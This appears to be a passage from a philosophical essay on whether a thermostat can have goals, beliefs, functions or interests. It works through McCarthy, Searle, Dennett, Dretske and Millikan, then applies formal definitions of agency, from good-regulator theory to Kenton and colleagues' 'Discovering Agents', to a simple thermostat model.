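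Even after we choose the system, we still have to explain why what keeps it going is good for it. A candle flame melts the wax and draws it up the wick, and the burning wax keeps the flame alight. The flame maintains itself, but few people would say that blowing it out is bad for it. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno exclude the flame because it has no distinct parts that make different contributions to keeping it going. This difference between a flame and a lizard is real and doesn't depend on an observer. It is less clear why having such parts would make it bad for a system to stop maintaining itself.

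## Whether a thermostat believes or wants anything

If a thermostat wanted its room to be at a certain temperature, missing that temperature would be a failure by the thermostat's own standard, whatever its owner thought. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, argued that we can properly credit a thermostat with a goal and a few beliefs, though most people would say that it wants nothing.

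### Three beliefs and a goal

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) considers a thermostat that turns the heat on a degree below the set temperature, turns it off a degree above, and leaves it as it is in between. He ascribes to it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. On his account, the thermostat has no opinion about the weather, or even about whether the heat is on.

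He treats an ascription of beliefs as a way of labelling a machine's states, and doesn't suppose that the strip contains sentences. In a good ascription, he says, the beliefs should be fairly consistent, change sensibly as information comes in, and include some of their own obvious consequences. The machine should mostly do what it believes will achieve its goals. If two ascriptions explain the behaviour equally well, the one with fewer beliefs is better. This last criterion excludes stones, because beliefs wouldn't help to explain anything a stone does.

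McCarthy admits that engineers can fully understand a thermostat without ascribing beliefs to it, and says he chose the example partly as a provocation. But he sees some benefit in ascribing them, because thermostats measure temperature in many different ways and the same three beliefs apply to all of them. Talking about beliefs can also help with repairs. When the upstairs of his own house was too hot, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. In fact, a controller had "tried" to shut off the hot water but couldn't because a valve was stuck.

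He compares ascribing beliefs to solving a cryptogram. Nobody proves that a solution is unique, but two different solutions almost never fit unless the message is very short. A thermostat may do so little that, as with a very short message, more than one set of beliefs fits it. The miscalibrated thermostat from earlier has its dial at 20 °C, but its contacts close at 21.5 °C. When the room is at 21.3 °C, the thermostat believes, on the three-belief scheme, that the room is too cold. This belief can't be mistaken, because "too cold" in this scheme only means cold enough to close the contacts.

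To allow for thermometer errors, McCarthy would use a richer scheme, with one belief about what the temperature should be and another about what it is. Suppose the room is at 21.3. The thermostat might believe that the room should be at 20 and is at 19.3, so that its second belief is false, or that the room should be at 22 and is at 21.3, so that its second belief is true. Both ascriptions fit everything the strip does, as two choices of reference value and sensor scale did for the engine that ran at 54.5 rpm. A digital thermostat with the same fault provides more evidence for choosing between them, because its memory holds 20.0 and its sensor reading is 19.3.

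### The candle under the thermostat

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, rejects McCarthy's claim that thermostats can be said to have beliefs. He says the study of the mind starts from facts such as that humans have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that denies this is false. He acknowledges that he gives no argument for this. He thinks people talk as if thermostats perceived things because tools are extensions of our purposes, so we naturally describe them in terms of purposes. He regards such descriptions as metaphors and thinks nothing follows from them about the tool.

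Searle also says that if the "hunk of metal on the wall" had real beliefs, they could be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious. This is too strict, since a person's belief that Paris is in France need not be nervous or dogmatic either. But Searle also says that a belief has conditions of satisfaction, meaning that the world must be a certain way for the belief to be true. It is harder to show that a thermostat meets this requirement.

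McCarthy (1980), replying to Searle in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, gives the example of a parent who tells a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so that it turns off the furnace. The child can use this explanation to predict correctly what will happen. McCarthy says he does not ascribe beliefs to all machinery, and he excludes telephones and light switches. He compares thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody would need a number system just to deal with sets that have no members or one, but a number system without 0 and 1 would be worse.

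Suppose the room is at 18 °C and the candle has heated the strip to 30 °C. "Fool" implies that the thermostat has a false belief about the room. But the experiment with the lamp showed that the thermostat controls the temperature of its strip, and the strip is hot. If the belief is about the strip, it is true and the thermostat hasn't been fooled. The child's prediction is correct on either interpretation, so its success doesn't show whether the belief is about the room or the strip.

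In his reply, McCarthy says that it is useful to ascribe beliefs only when they best express what *someone* knows about a system, so the child may need to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat even if the engineer does not. Searle had already objected that if the distinction between mental and nonmental depended on the observer, anyone could treat people as nonmental and hurricanes as mental. McCarthy's criteria partly guard against this, because beliefs ascribed to a hurricane would have to account economically for its path. But they don't settle whether the thermostat has beliefs or whether some people just find it convenient to say so.

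### What depends on an observer

Searle developed his distinction between intrinsic and observer-relative features later, mainly in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) and *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995). On his account, a screwdriver's mass is intrinsic, but the object is a screwdriver only because people make it, use it or regard it as one.

Searle argues that every function is observer-relative, including natural ones. The heart causes blood to circulate, and this is an intrinsic fact about it. When we call pumping blood the heart's *function*, we add that circulation serves something we value, usually survival. If people cared above all about praising God with thumping noises, he says, they would take thumping to be the heart's function. On his view, malfunction is observer-relative too, because a thing can malfunction only relative to a function.

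Observer-relative facts can still be objective in the sense that people can be right or wrong about them. Someone who takes the thermostat for a doorbell, for example, is mistaken. The attitudes these facts depend on are also not themselves observer-relative. An occupant who wants the room at 21 °C wants it whether or not a neighbour describes her that way.

Under this distinction, the claims that a thermostat is for keeping rooms warm and that it is miscalibrated are observer-relative. But the contacts close when the strip cools to 21.5 °C, whatever anyone wants. And if weather or an open window moves the room away from 22 °C, the furnace brings it back within certain limits. This describes what would happen under various conditions without referring to anyone's purposes.

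We describe a thermostat as regulating temperature because its owner is interested in warmth. At constant air pressure, the same thermostat also holds the density of the air near 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre. Both are facts about the room and the device, and calling one of the two values the setpoint adds the owner's interest to a fact that doesn't depend on it.

Searle himself seems to allow this. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* he argues that computation is observer-relative because it is defined by symbols, and nothing is a symbol until someone assigns it that role. In a blog post about the argument, Miller notes that Searle contrasts computation with carburettors and thermostats, which can also be made from many materials but are defined by their physical effects.

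This makes the number stored as a digital thermostat's setpoint observer-relative in just Searle's sense, even though that device seemed to have the clearest setpoint. If its memory stores 20.0 °C as 200 tenths of a degree, in the eight bits 11001000, the same bits stand for −56 under another common convention. A sensor reading of 19.3, stored as 193, becomes −63. The difference is 7 under both conventions, and the furnace lights under both. Under a stranger convention, the circuit wouldn't be subtracting at all, but the furnace would still light. The strip thermostat has no stored number to reinterpret, only a temperature at which two pieces of metal touch.

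### Prediction and real patterns

The philosopher Daniel Dennett tried to keep McCarthy's test of usefulness without making belief depend on the observer. *True Believers* (Dennett 1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. The first works from its physical make-up, and the second assumes that it will do what it was designed to do, as people do with alarm clocks. The third treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Dennett calls this third strategy the intentional stance, and says that anything whose behaviour it predicts reliably and in detail is a true believer.

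A lectern fails the test because ascribing beliefs and desires to it doesn't help anyone predict what it will do. We could say that it wants to stay at the centre of the civilised world and believes it is there now, but everyone already knew that it would stay put. Ascribing beliefs to a thermostat does help someone who doesn't know its mechanism. Dennett finds it intolerable that something should be a believer for one observer and not for a cleverer one. His solution is that we are free to choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but the facts about how well it would work are "perfectly objective".

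To support this, Dennett imagines Martians who calculate the movements of particles and can therefore predict people as easily as engineers predict thermostats. They foresee every motion of a stockbroker's finger as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. But the stockbroker could have placed the order with countless other movements, and the market would have reacted in the same way. If the Martians don't see this, Dennett says, they have missed a real pattern. So being able to predict a person's movements from physics doesn't show that the person has no beliefs.

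In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett defines patterns more exactly. A pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list, whether or not anybody has found that description. Suppose a thermostat's record shows the strip's temperature and the furnace's state once a minute for a day. The furnace column has 1,440 entries. Given the temperatures and the first entry, one can reconstruct the rest from the rule that the furnace turns on at 21.5, turns off at 22.5, and otherwise stays as it is. By Dennett's standard, that pattern is real even if nobody reads the record.

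But the rule doesn't mention beliefs. McCarthy's version, in which the thermostat believes that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, reconstructs the column equally well, but only if one defines "too cold" as 21.5 or below, which makes it the same rule in different words. The looser claim that the thermostat wants the room at 22 reconstructs it less accurately, because it suggests that the furnace should come on at 21.8, and it doesn't.

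The philosopher Jonathan Bennett treats this sort of match as a reason to reject the goal description. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, he replaces "the thermostat does what it can to keep the room close to 68 degrees" with a statement about a switch that closes at 66 °F and opens at 70 °F. He holds that a goal description is false when one physical mechanism explains everything the goal was supposed to explain. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* contrasts this with an animal that seeks food in many ways and in response to many kinds of input. No single physiological explanation, it argues, covers just those cases.

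"False" may be too strong, since a less exact description can be true. It can be true that the furnace runs more in winter, even though the switching rule is more exact. But Bennett gives a good reason to think that attributing goals to a thermostat explains little. He also points out that goals would explain more in a system with many ways to reach the same result. A mammal, for example, can keep warm by shivering, narrowing its blood vessels or moving into the sun.

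### Adding sensors and effectors

Dennett calls the thermostat about as degenerate an intentional system as could hold anyone's attention. He allows it about half a dozen beliefs, including some about the boiler that McCarthy left out, but then denies them most of their content. He argues that the thermostat has no concept of heat, since the same control mechanism with a different sensor and output could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. We can therefore say only that it believes some A is too F or too G.

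If an engineer replaces a digital thermostat's temperature sensor with a float gauge that reports centimetres, and its furnace with a pump, the same program will keep a tank filled to about 20 centimetres. Before the swap, the number 20 in its memory represented a room's temperature only because a temperature sensor and a furnace were attached.

Dennett then imagines improving the device. It gets an eye that can recognise people huddled and shivering, an ear so that they can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It chooses its own fuel, buys from the cheapest dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition makes it harder to move the device to another job. If the engineer connected this version to a water tank, its information about shivering people and fuel bills would no longer match what it controlled. Eventually only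 one interpretation is possible in practice, though Dennett adds that this is never so in principle.

The same additions would change the status of the two-degree calibration fault. In the simple device, nothing responds to the disagreement between dial and room. A device that could detect the occupant opening a window and complaining might lower its own switching temperatures. The temperature she wants would then affect the loop without her turning the dial. If the thermometer showed 20 °C, the dial was set to 20 °C and she kept complaining, the device's goal would still be unclear until someone tested which of these it followed.

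Dennett holds that there is no point in the series from thermostat to person at which real belief begins. *There's no observer-independent fact of the matter*, a contribution to a discussion of his idea, concludes that nothing either really is or really isn't an agent. This goes further than Dennett's *True Believers*, which calls belief an objective phenomenon. Dennett allows that two interpretations can be equally good, with nothing to decide between them, but he considers it an objective fact that they are equally good.

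McCarthy was less troubled by the lack of a boundary. In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), he argues that concepts such as belief make sense only within approximate theories, and that demanding exact truth conditions in every possible situation needlessly destroys them. This seems right about the difference between his three beliefs and Dennett's half a dozen. It helps less with the candle, because that is an ordinary situation and McCarthy himself used it to show that the concept works.

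### Whose reasons wired the furnace

Fred Dretske, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), asks instead whether the meaning of a state inside a thing explains the movement that state causes. He uses the thermostat to show how a state can cause movement without its meaning explaining that movement. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* describes the comparison he starts from. An indicator registers the room's temperature, as a belief might, and the furnace turns on only if the room is colder than the desired temperature, which stands in for a desire.

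Dretske distinguishes two kinds of cause. The triggering cause is the cooling of the room, which makes the furnace light now. The structuring cause is whatever made cooling light the furnace rather than, say, open the garage door. For the thermostat, that was the actions of the people who designed and installed it. They put the strip in the furnace circuit because its curvature indicates temperature, and so gave it the job of indicating temperature. What the curvature indicates helps explain the wiring, but only through what the designers knew and wanted.

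Dretske contrasts this with an animal that learns. Suppose pressing a bar brings a rat food only when a light is on. At first, the brain state that registers the light has no special connection with pressing. After enough rewards, it acquires one *because* it registers the light. No engineer made this connection. The meaning of the state explains the behaviour through the rat's own history, so Dretske says that the rat presses for a reason of its own.

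The account of the strip leaves out that manufacturers also need it to move. A crystal that changed colour with temperature could indicate the temperature as well as the strip does, but couldn't push a contact closed. So the strip is in the circuit only partly because of what it indicates. This doesn't show that the thermostat has reasons of its own, because both reasons for using the strip were the manufacturer's.

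Dretske would find it harder to deny beliefs to a thermostat that learned. Suppose one leaves the factory with sensors for temperature, light and humidity, and a button for complaints. It tries controlling the furnace with each sensor in turn and keeps the connection that brings the fewest complaints. After a month the temperature sensor controls the furnace because it indicates temperature. The makers decided that complaints would count against a connection, but a rat that learns to press a bar for food is in a similar position, since an experimenter decided that the bar would deliver food and the rat didn't choose to find food rewarding.

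Dretske's distinction also shows that the designers' reasons explain why the miscalibrated thermostat has a switch that responds to cold, but not why its contacts close at 21.5 °C instead of 19.5 °C. Nobody wanted the higher temperature, and its structuring cause is a badly adjusted screw rather than anyone's reasons.

### Functions inherited from designers

Ruth Millikan's theory explains what is wrong with that screw. Traits such as the lizard's fever get their functions from what earlier copies did. *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) also describes derived functions, which a thing has when something else, such as a person's intention, performs its own function by producing that thing. A designer's intention to keep rooms at the temperature shown on the dial has the function of bringing that about, and it normally does so through the thermostat. The thermostat therefore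 has the derived function of keeping the room at the temperature on its dial, and it is failing when the room is at 22.

Derived functions also allow Millikan to call it misrepresentation when a candle heats the thermostat's strip, which the child's prediction alone would not justify. The makers meant the furnace to respond to the room, and used the strip because its temperature normally follows the room's. The strip's bending therefore has the function of corresponding to the room's temperature, which it fails to do when the candle is underneath.

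Searle and Millikan both trace the thermostat's function to people, but they disagree about the empty house from the beginning of the question. On Millikan's theory, the function depends on how the thermostat came to exist, so it remains after everyone who knew about the thermostat has died. For Searle, the function depends on people's attitudes. A forgotten thermostat can still have its function, just as he says a dollar bill lost under the floor of the printing works is still money, because people still have a practice of using dollars. But if nobody anywhere used thermostats any more, the one in the empty house would have no function on Searle's view, even if the furnace still lit at 21.5.

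### A thermostat made by accident

The scrapyard storm that assembled a governor could also arrange a bimetal strip, two contacts and a screw exactly like those in the miscalibrated thermostat, including scratches under the pointer that look like "20". If the device then blew into an abandoned building and its wires fell across the terminals of a working furnace, the building would settle at about 22 °C.

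Everything the earlier tests measured is the same in the two devices. On a bench, both sets of contacts close at 21.5 and open at 22.5. If a window breaks, both furnaces run longer. Powers's test would give the same result for both. McCarthy's criteria don't mention history, so the accidental device has the same three beliefs by those criteria, and Dennett's stance works just as well for predicting what it does. Dennett says the stance works on a thermostat because it is well designed, which can't explain why it works on the accidental device. His other explanation, the way the machinery works, applies to both.

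Dretske and Millikan have to treat the two differently. Nobody connected the accidental strip to the furnace because of what it indicates, and it isn't a copy of anything. Like the arms of the accidental governor, it has no function, so it isn't failing when the scratches look like "20" and the room is at 22. Dretske says in *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995) that if lightning produced an exact copy of a car with a stuck fuel gauge, the copy's gauge wouldn't be broken, because it was never supposed to show the fuel level.

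This is easy to accept for cars and thermostats but harder for a person. Donald Davidson imagined in 1987 that lightning turns a dead tree into an exact double of him, Swampman, who walks home and talks to Davidson's friends. Millikan had already accepted that an accidental double of a person would have no beliefs or intentions, even if its consciousness were just like the original's. Many people find this incredible, since the double would go to the fridge for milk as reliably as the original. But this is an objection to a theory of belief, and it gives no reason to say that the scratches on the accidental thermostat are wrong about the room.

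Suppose a traveller then moves into the building, finds it too warm and turns the screw until the room stays at 21. From then on the device can fail by her standard, and anyone who thinks that use can confer a function will say that it now has one. Its contacts already closed at a definite temperature before she arrived, and turning the screw changed that temperature.

### Whether a setpoint gives a thing interests

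One might think that a goal gives a thing a stake in what happens, even if the thing feels nothing. Some environmental philosophers make a similar claim about plants. An oak feels nothing, but drought seems bad for the oak itself, not only for people who like oaks. Paul W. Taylor, in *Respect for Nature* (1986), explains this by calling each organism a teleological centre of life, whose activities are directed to its own survival and well-being.

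"The Good of Non-Sentient Entities", a 2013 paper by John Basl and Ronald Sandler, is mainly about organisms that biologists design and build, but its argument also applies to ordinary artefacts. If an oak has a good of its own without having feelings, the best candidate for what grounds that good is that the oak's parts and processes are for certain ends. To say this without assuming a purpose behind nature, one has to explain it by selection. Leaves are for photosynthesis because photosynthesis is why leaves spread. A thermostat's parts are also there because of what they do, since designers selected them for it. Basl and Sandler argue that if being organised for ends by selection gives the oak a good, there is no principled reason to deny one to the thermostat.

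They accept the conclusion as an unwelcome consequence of the view. Having a good in this sense doesn't show that anyone has a duty to promote it. In *The Death of the Ethic of Life* (2019), Basl uses the parallel between organisms and artefacts to argue against the idea that all living things matter morally. He thinks it is absurd to owe anything to artefacts for their own sake, and concludes that being organised for ends can't be enough to make an oak matter either.

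Taylor replied to cases of this kind that a machine's goals come from its makers, whereas an organism's are its own. But a goal's origin is a weak basis for the distinction. If a laboratory assembled a bacterium from purchased DNA, its organisation would come from designers, yet it might be chemically identical to a wild one. If starvation is bad for the wild bacterium, it is hard to see why it wouldn't be bad for the assembled one.

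Sune Holm, in "Teleology and Biocentrism" (2017), considers a better reply for those who want to keep the oak and exclude the thermostat. They can rely on self-maintenance instead of selection, since an oak makes and repairs its own leaves and a thermostat doesn't make its own strip. This treats both bacteria alike. But they must still explain why a system's keeping itself going should be *good* for it, which is the problem raised by the candle flame.

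The selection account also has trouble saying what would be good for an artefact. If the thermostat's good lies in doing what its designers selected it for, it would benefit from having its contacts kept clean and from having the screw turned so that the room matches the dial. But a homing torpedo would then be best off when it blew itself up. The navy has reason to call that a success, but it is much less clear that the explosion is good for the torpedo.

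The setpoint plays no part in Basl and Sandler's argument, which would apply equally to a hammer. A hammer regulates nothing, but designers also selected its shape for what it does. The accidental thermostat holds its building at 22 °C, but it has no good of its own on this account because it has no history of selection. Someone could instead claim that anything that regulates a quantity has interests, whatever its history. They would then have to say that the storm created something with interests, and that breaking a window on a cold night made things worse for it.

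A simpler reply is that nothing can be good or bad for a thing that feels nothing. Peter Singer holds that only something that can suffer or enjoy things can have interests. On his view, the occupant has an interest in whether the room is at 21 °C or 22 °C, and the thermostat does not. But his view also implies that the oak has no interest in rain, which Taylor denies.

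## Formal definitions of agency applied to a thermostat

Some mathematicians and AI researchers have tried to define agency precisely enough to calculate whether a given system has it. A thermostat has so few states that one can apply their definitions to it by hand. This makes it easier to see which parts of an answer depend on the thermostat and which depend on the person doing the calculation.

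### Good sets and regulating sets

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed that any good regulator of a system must be a model of it. Virgo and colleagues point out that the proof covered only regulators that are not needlessly complex, and that researchers in artificial life have built many devices that work with no apparent model inside. They defend the claim by redefining what it means to have a model, so that a regulator has one if an observer can consistently describe it as having beliefs about its surroundings.

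One formal definition of a good regulator starts with a device and an environment that affect each other in steps. At each step the device acts according to its current state, the environment changes and gives the device a sensor reading, and the device updates its state. An observer then adds the good set, G, which contains the combined states of device and environment that count as success. The device is a good regulator if G contains a regulating set, R, which must be non-empty and "forward-closed", meaning that once the system is in R it never leaves.

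Suppose a room warms by 1 °C per step while the heater is on and cools by 1 °C per step while it is off. The thermostat turns the heater on when the reading is 20 °C or lower, turns it off at 22 °C or higher, and otherwise leaves it as it is. If the room starts at 20 °C with the heater on, the system repeats four states:

(on, 20) → (on, 21) → (off, 22) → (off, 21) → (on, 20).

These four states form a regulating set. The thermostat is a good regulator if the good set is every state in which the room is between 19 and 25 °C. It is also a good regulator if the good set runs from 15 to 30 °C, or if it consists of 20, 21, 22 and 90 °C, a set nobody would want as a goal. It is not a good regulator for 21 to 25 °C, because the room drops to 20 °C once in every cycle.

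The system ends up in this cycle wherever it starts. A room at 30 °C eventually cools to 22 with the heater off, and a room at 10 °C eventually warms to 20 with the heater on. Every regulating set must therefore contain all four states of the cycle, so the thermostat is a good regulator for exactly those good sets that contain them. This rules out endless possible goals, such as staying at 24 °C, but leaves endless others.

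Virgo and colleagues leave the choice among the remaining goals to the observer, because the good set is about what *should* happen. A robot's good set may be part of its designer's specification. They suggest that a biologist could treat an organism's good set as a fiction that stands in for a hypothesis about how the organism evolved.

### Beliefs for a device with two states

The regulating set also determines the beliefs that an observer can attribute to the device. For each state x of the device, the belief map gives the environment states y that occur with it in R:

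ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}.

Several regulating sets can fit inside one good set, and each gives different beliefs. For the good set of 19 to 25 °C, the smallest regulating set is the four-state cycle. The largest contains every combination of heater state and temperature in that range except (off, 19) and (on, 25), because the room would then cool to 18 °C or warm to 26 °C.

| Regulating set | Belief when on (°C) | Belief when off (°C) |
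|---|---|---|
| Four-state cycle | 20 or 21 | 21 or 22 |
| Largest within 19–25 °C | 19 to 24 | 20 to 25 |

The beliefs have to change as a careful reasoner's would. In the first row, the thermostat believes the room is at 20 or 21 when the heater is on, so it should expect 21 or 22 after one step of heating. If the reading is 22, the thermostat switches off and its belief becomes "21 or 22", although a person would know that the room is at exactly 22. Virgo and colleagues allow a reasoner to forget information, provided that the new belief still includes every possibility the evidence has not ruled out. This thermostat has to forget the exact reading because its only memory is whether it is on or off.

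According to their theorem, a device is a good regulator exactly when an observer can assign it beliefs that update consistently in this way and always imply that the goal is met. In this example, every belief assigned to the thermostat puts the room between 19 and 25 °C.

Nothing in the thermostat favours one row of the table over the other. Virgo and colleagues say it makes no sense to ask which interpretation is correct, unless the question is really about something outside the system, such as the designer's intention. They add that the choice is not arbitrary, because the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real. In the model, every choice of regulating set assigns the thermostat, when it is off, a belief that allows both 21 and 22, so an observer who says that it then believes the room is at 15 is mistaken.

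The theorem also covers a doorstop, which has one state and no sensors. If the door stays open, an observer can say that the doorstop always believes the door is open and always gets what it wants. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and don't recommend taking it seriously. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with new evidence.

The doorstop counts as a good regulator because the definition doesn't require a regulator to oppose anything. A thermostat with its wires cut, in a cellar that stays at 21 °C all year, is a good regulator for 19 to 25 °C. Carrying a hot stove into the cellar would show that the thermostat controls nothing. So being a good regulator in this sense requires less than being a feedback controller.

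### Removing the observer

Virgo and colleagues list the choices an observer has to make: which system to treat as the agent and where its boundary lies, what it is trying to do, and how it is doing it. They suggest ways to take these choices away from the observer.

One option is to study every possible boundary, goal and method together. For the model thermostat, the complete list of goals consists of every good set that contains the four states. This list doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, but it doesn't identify a setpoint, because it includes both 20 to 22 °C and 15 to 30 °C without ranking them.

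Another approach is to score the choices numerically. One could, for example, prefer the smallest good set that the device keeps to, which here is the four-state cycle. This has some appeal, since anyone who does the calculation gets 20 to 22 °C. But if a badly adjusted screw makes the thermostat switch at 22 and 24 °C instead, the smallest good set moves to 22 to 24 °C. An open window could still push the room out of that range for a while, but a calibration fault could never count as a failure, because the target would move with the fault.

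The last suggestion, from biology, is that the good set is all the states in which the system still exists. For a mammal, this excludes body temperatures that would kill it. But a thermostat survives at both 5 °C and 40 °C, so its good set would have little to do with heating a room. In a mild climate, the thermostat with cut wires would stay in that set just as well as a working one.

### Four conditions and a broken thermostat

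Abel and colleagues go further and argue that agency itself depends on a reference frame. Their definition, adapted from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, requires an agent to have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its actions to what it senses in pursuit of that goal. They argue that deciding whether a system meets any of these conditions requires a choice that the system doesn't settle. A reference frame is the collection of those choices.

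They illustrate the boundary with Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which one can count as part of the person or the surroundings. Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, had earlier made the existence of a goal depend on where a boundary is drawn. On her account, goal-directed behaviour takes many starting states to a few final ones. If the model room can start at any whole number of degrees from 10 to 30, with the heater on or off, it has 42 possible starting states and ends up in one of four.

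But the lost information is still in the fuel record. If the room is at 21 °C after eight steps, and the heater ran for seven of them, the room must have started at 15 °C. An observer who counts the gas meter as part of the system can recover the starting temperature, and on Samengo's account that larger system no longer has a goal. The room settles between 20 and 22 °C whether or not the observer counts the meter.

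Abel and colleagues' main argument about goals is that every system with outputs can be described as if it had one. They say that even a broken thermostat, whose output always sets the room to 20 °C, can be understood as having the goal of doing so, and that a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. They also mention a standard result from research on inferring goals from behaviour: if a system gets no reward whatever happens, all its actions are equally good, so this "goal" is consistent with anything it does. Distinguishing meaningful goals from meaningless ones requires a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals.

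They don't say how the thermostat is broken. Suppose its contacts have stuck and the heater delivers constant power that keeps the house 20 degrees warmer than the air outside. The house is then at 20 °C when it is 0 °C outside, and at 10 °C when it is −10 °C outside. From the goal "keep the room at 20" we would predict that the heater works harder in the cold, but its power stays the same. The goal "always deliver this much power" fits, but it adds nothing to the fact that the output is constant.

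The broken thermostat also fails their fourth condition. They describe two standards for adapting. The first counts any change of output in response to input. The second excludes fixed rules, even those that give different outputs for different inputs. A working thermostat is adaptive only by the first standard, which supports their claim. The broken one is adaptive by neither, because its output never changes, so it is not an agent under either standard even if one grants it a goal.

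### From needing a frame to an arbitrary choice

Abel and colleagues repeatedly call the choice of frame "arbitrary". This could mean that the system doesn't determine which frame to use, or that nobody has a good reason to prefer one frame to another. Their arguments support the first claim, but the second doesn't follow from it.

Whether chocolate is poisonous depends on who eats it. An amount that is harmless to a child can kill a small dog. The chocolate's properties don't determine whether to ask about children or dogs, but a vet has good reason to ask about dogs. Similarly, someone who wants to know whether pipes will freeze has reason to ask whether the thermostat keeps the house above 5 °C, but not whether it keeps the house at 20, 21, 22 or 90 °C.

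Some facts don't depend on an observer's choice, even when the observer is free to choose. A passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 100 km/h relative to the track. We can use either frame, but whether the train hits a lorry at a crossing is the same in both. Similarly, the observer may choose the good set in the thermostat model, but every good set that the thermostat keeps to contains the same four states.

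*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) takes a similar position. It defines agenthood relative to several choices, including what counts as outside the system and how far ahead one looks. It says this doesn't make agenthood an arbitrary observer effect, because its claims compare systems under the same choices. We could compare the working and broken thermostats this way. With the same boundary, the same goal of 19 to 25 °C and the same cold week, only the working one keeps to the goal.

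Abel and colleagues could reply that any reason for preferring a frame comes from somebody's purpose, such as wanting to save the pipes, and not from the thermostat. This is right, but it only repeats the first claim. They also say it is unclear which principles for choosing frames are defensible, and propose to compare them in later work. If some turn out to be more defensible than others, the choice won't be arbitrary in the second sense. They acknowledge that they have neither a mathematical definition of a frame nor a proof that agency depends on one.

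### Comparing two predictions

Two earlier proposals would narrow the choice. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare how well two kinds of description predict what a system does. A device description gives a rule from inputs to outputs. An agent description gives a goal and assumes that the system mostly takes the best action for reaching it. This turns Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. If both kinds of description start out equally probable, then

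P(agent) = M_g/(M_g + M_d),

where M_g is the probability that the agent descriptions, taken together, gave to the observed behaviour, and M_d is the probability that the device descriptions gave to it.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the agent description, each possible goal was to reach one of the balloons. In the device description, each possible rule chose the next move from the last move and whatever was in front of the triangle. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description was about 940 times as probable as the device description. The agent description was also more probable when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough. When the triangle followed the walls, the device description was much more probable, even though an onlooker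 might have said that the triangle wanted to avoid them.

They didn't run the test on a thermostat, but they describe it as a borderline case. The descriptions "if the temperature is below the command, start heating" and "make sure the temperature is close to the command" are about equally simple, so neither has a clear advantage.

Suppose first that the model thermostat's goal is to keep the room as close as possible to 21 °C. At 20 the best action is to heat, and at 22 it is to cool. At 21 either action moves the room one degree away, so the agent description gives each a probability of one half. The device description uses the switching rule, which predicts every step correctly. The room is at 21 on two of the four steps in each cycle, so each cycle makes the device description four times as probable relative to the agent description. After ten cycles, the odds are about a million to one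 that the thermostat is a device.

A small change to the goal removes this advantage. If the goal is to stay near 21 and also to switch as seldom as possible, the best action at 21 is to carry on as before, which is what the thermostat does. Both descriptions then predict every step, so no further observation can separate them, and the result depends on their starting weights. In one version of the method, each extra bit in a description halves its weight. If the goal takes three more bits to describe than the rule, the odds stay at eight to one in favour of a device. In a different programming language, the goal might have the shorter description.

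So for a thermostat, the result of this test depends on the observer, as Orseau and colleagues accept when they call the probability subjective. The test works much better on a complicated system, such as their example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. A mechanical description of AlphaGo's network would mostly be a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is very short.

The designer doesn't affect the result of this test if one applies it to the thermostat alone. The thermostat assembled by accident in the storm switches at the same temperatures as a manufactured one, so it gets the same probability. But one could apply the test to a larger system that includes the designers. Its inputs would be customers' needs and its outputs thermostats, with one kind for heaters, another with the contacts reversed for coolers, and others for greenhouses and incubators. One can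 predict these products more briefly from the aim of giving each customer the temperature they want than from a separate rule for each product, so the larger system probably counts as an agent.

A test based only on behaviour can also miss an agent that has no chance to act. A prisoner tied to a chair, for example, is still an agent but moves much as an inanimate object would. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) points out that a brain doesn't lose its capacity for agency when the body can't carry out its intentions.

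### Reversing the heater

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their policy, the rule by which they act, if their actions affected the world in a different way. The paper gives the example of a rock that is just the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water as well as anything could, so a test of actual behaviour might count it as an agent. But it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

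The paper's main example is a mouse that starts between two squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time and in the left-hand square 10% of the time. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose 75% of the time and slips to the other one 25% of the time. Going right gets it the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If someone changes the setup so that the cheese is usually on the left, a mouse that has had time to learn this will go left.

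The test also shows what the mouse's goal is. If someone breaks the link between the mouse's position and the cheese, the mouse stops adjusting to how slippery the ice is. So the mouse cares about its position only as a means of getting cheese.

Kenton and colleagues imagine changing a thermostat's heater so that it cools the room. Suppose that in the model "on" now removes a degree and "off" adds one. At 20 °C the thermostat is on, so the room falls to 19, 18 and 17 while the thermostat stays on. It doesn't adapt, so on this definition it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, they say that the process of training a program by reward is an agent, but that the finished program usually isn't if nothing in it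 can change any more.

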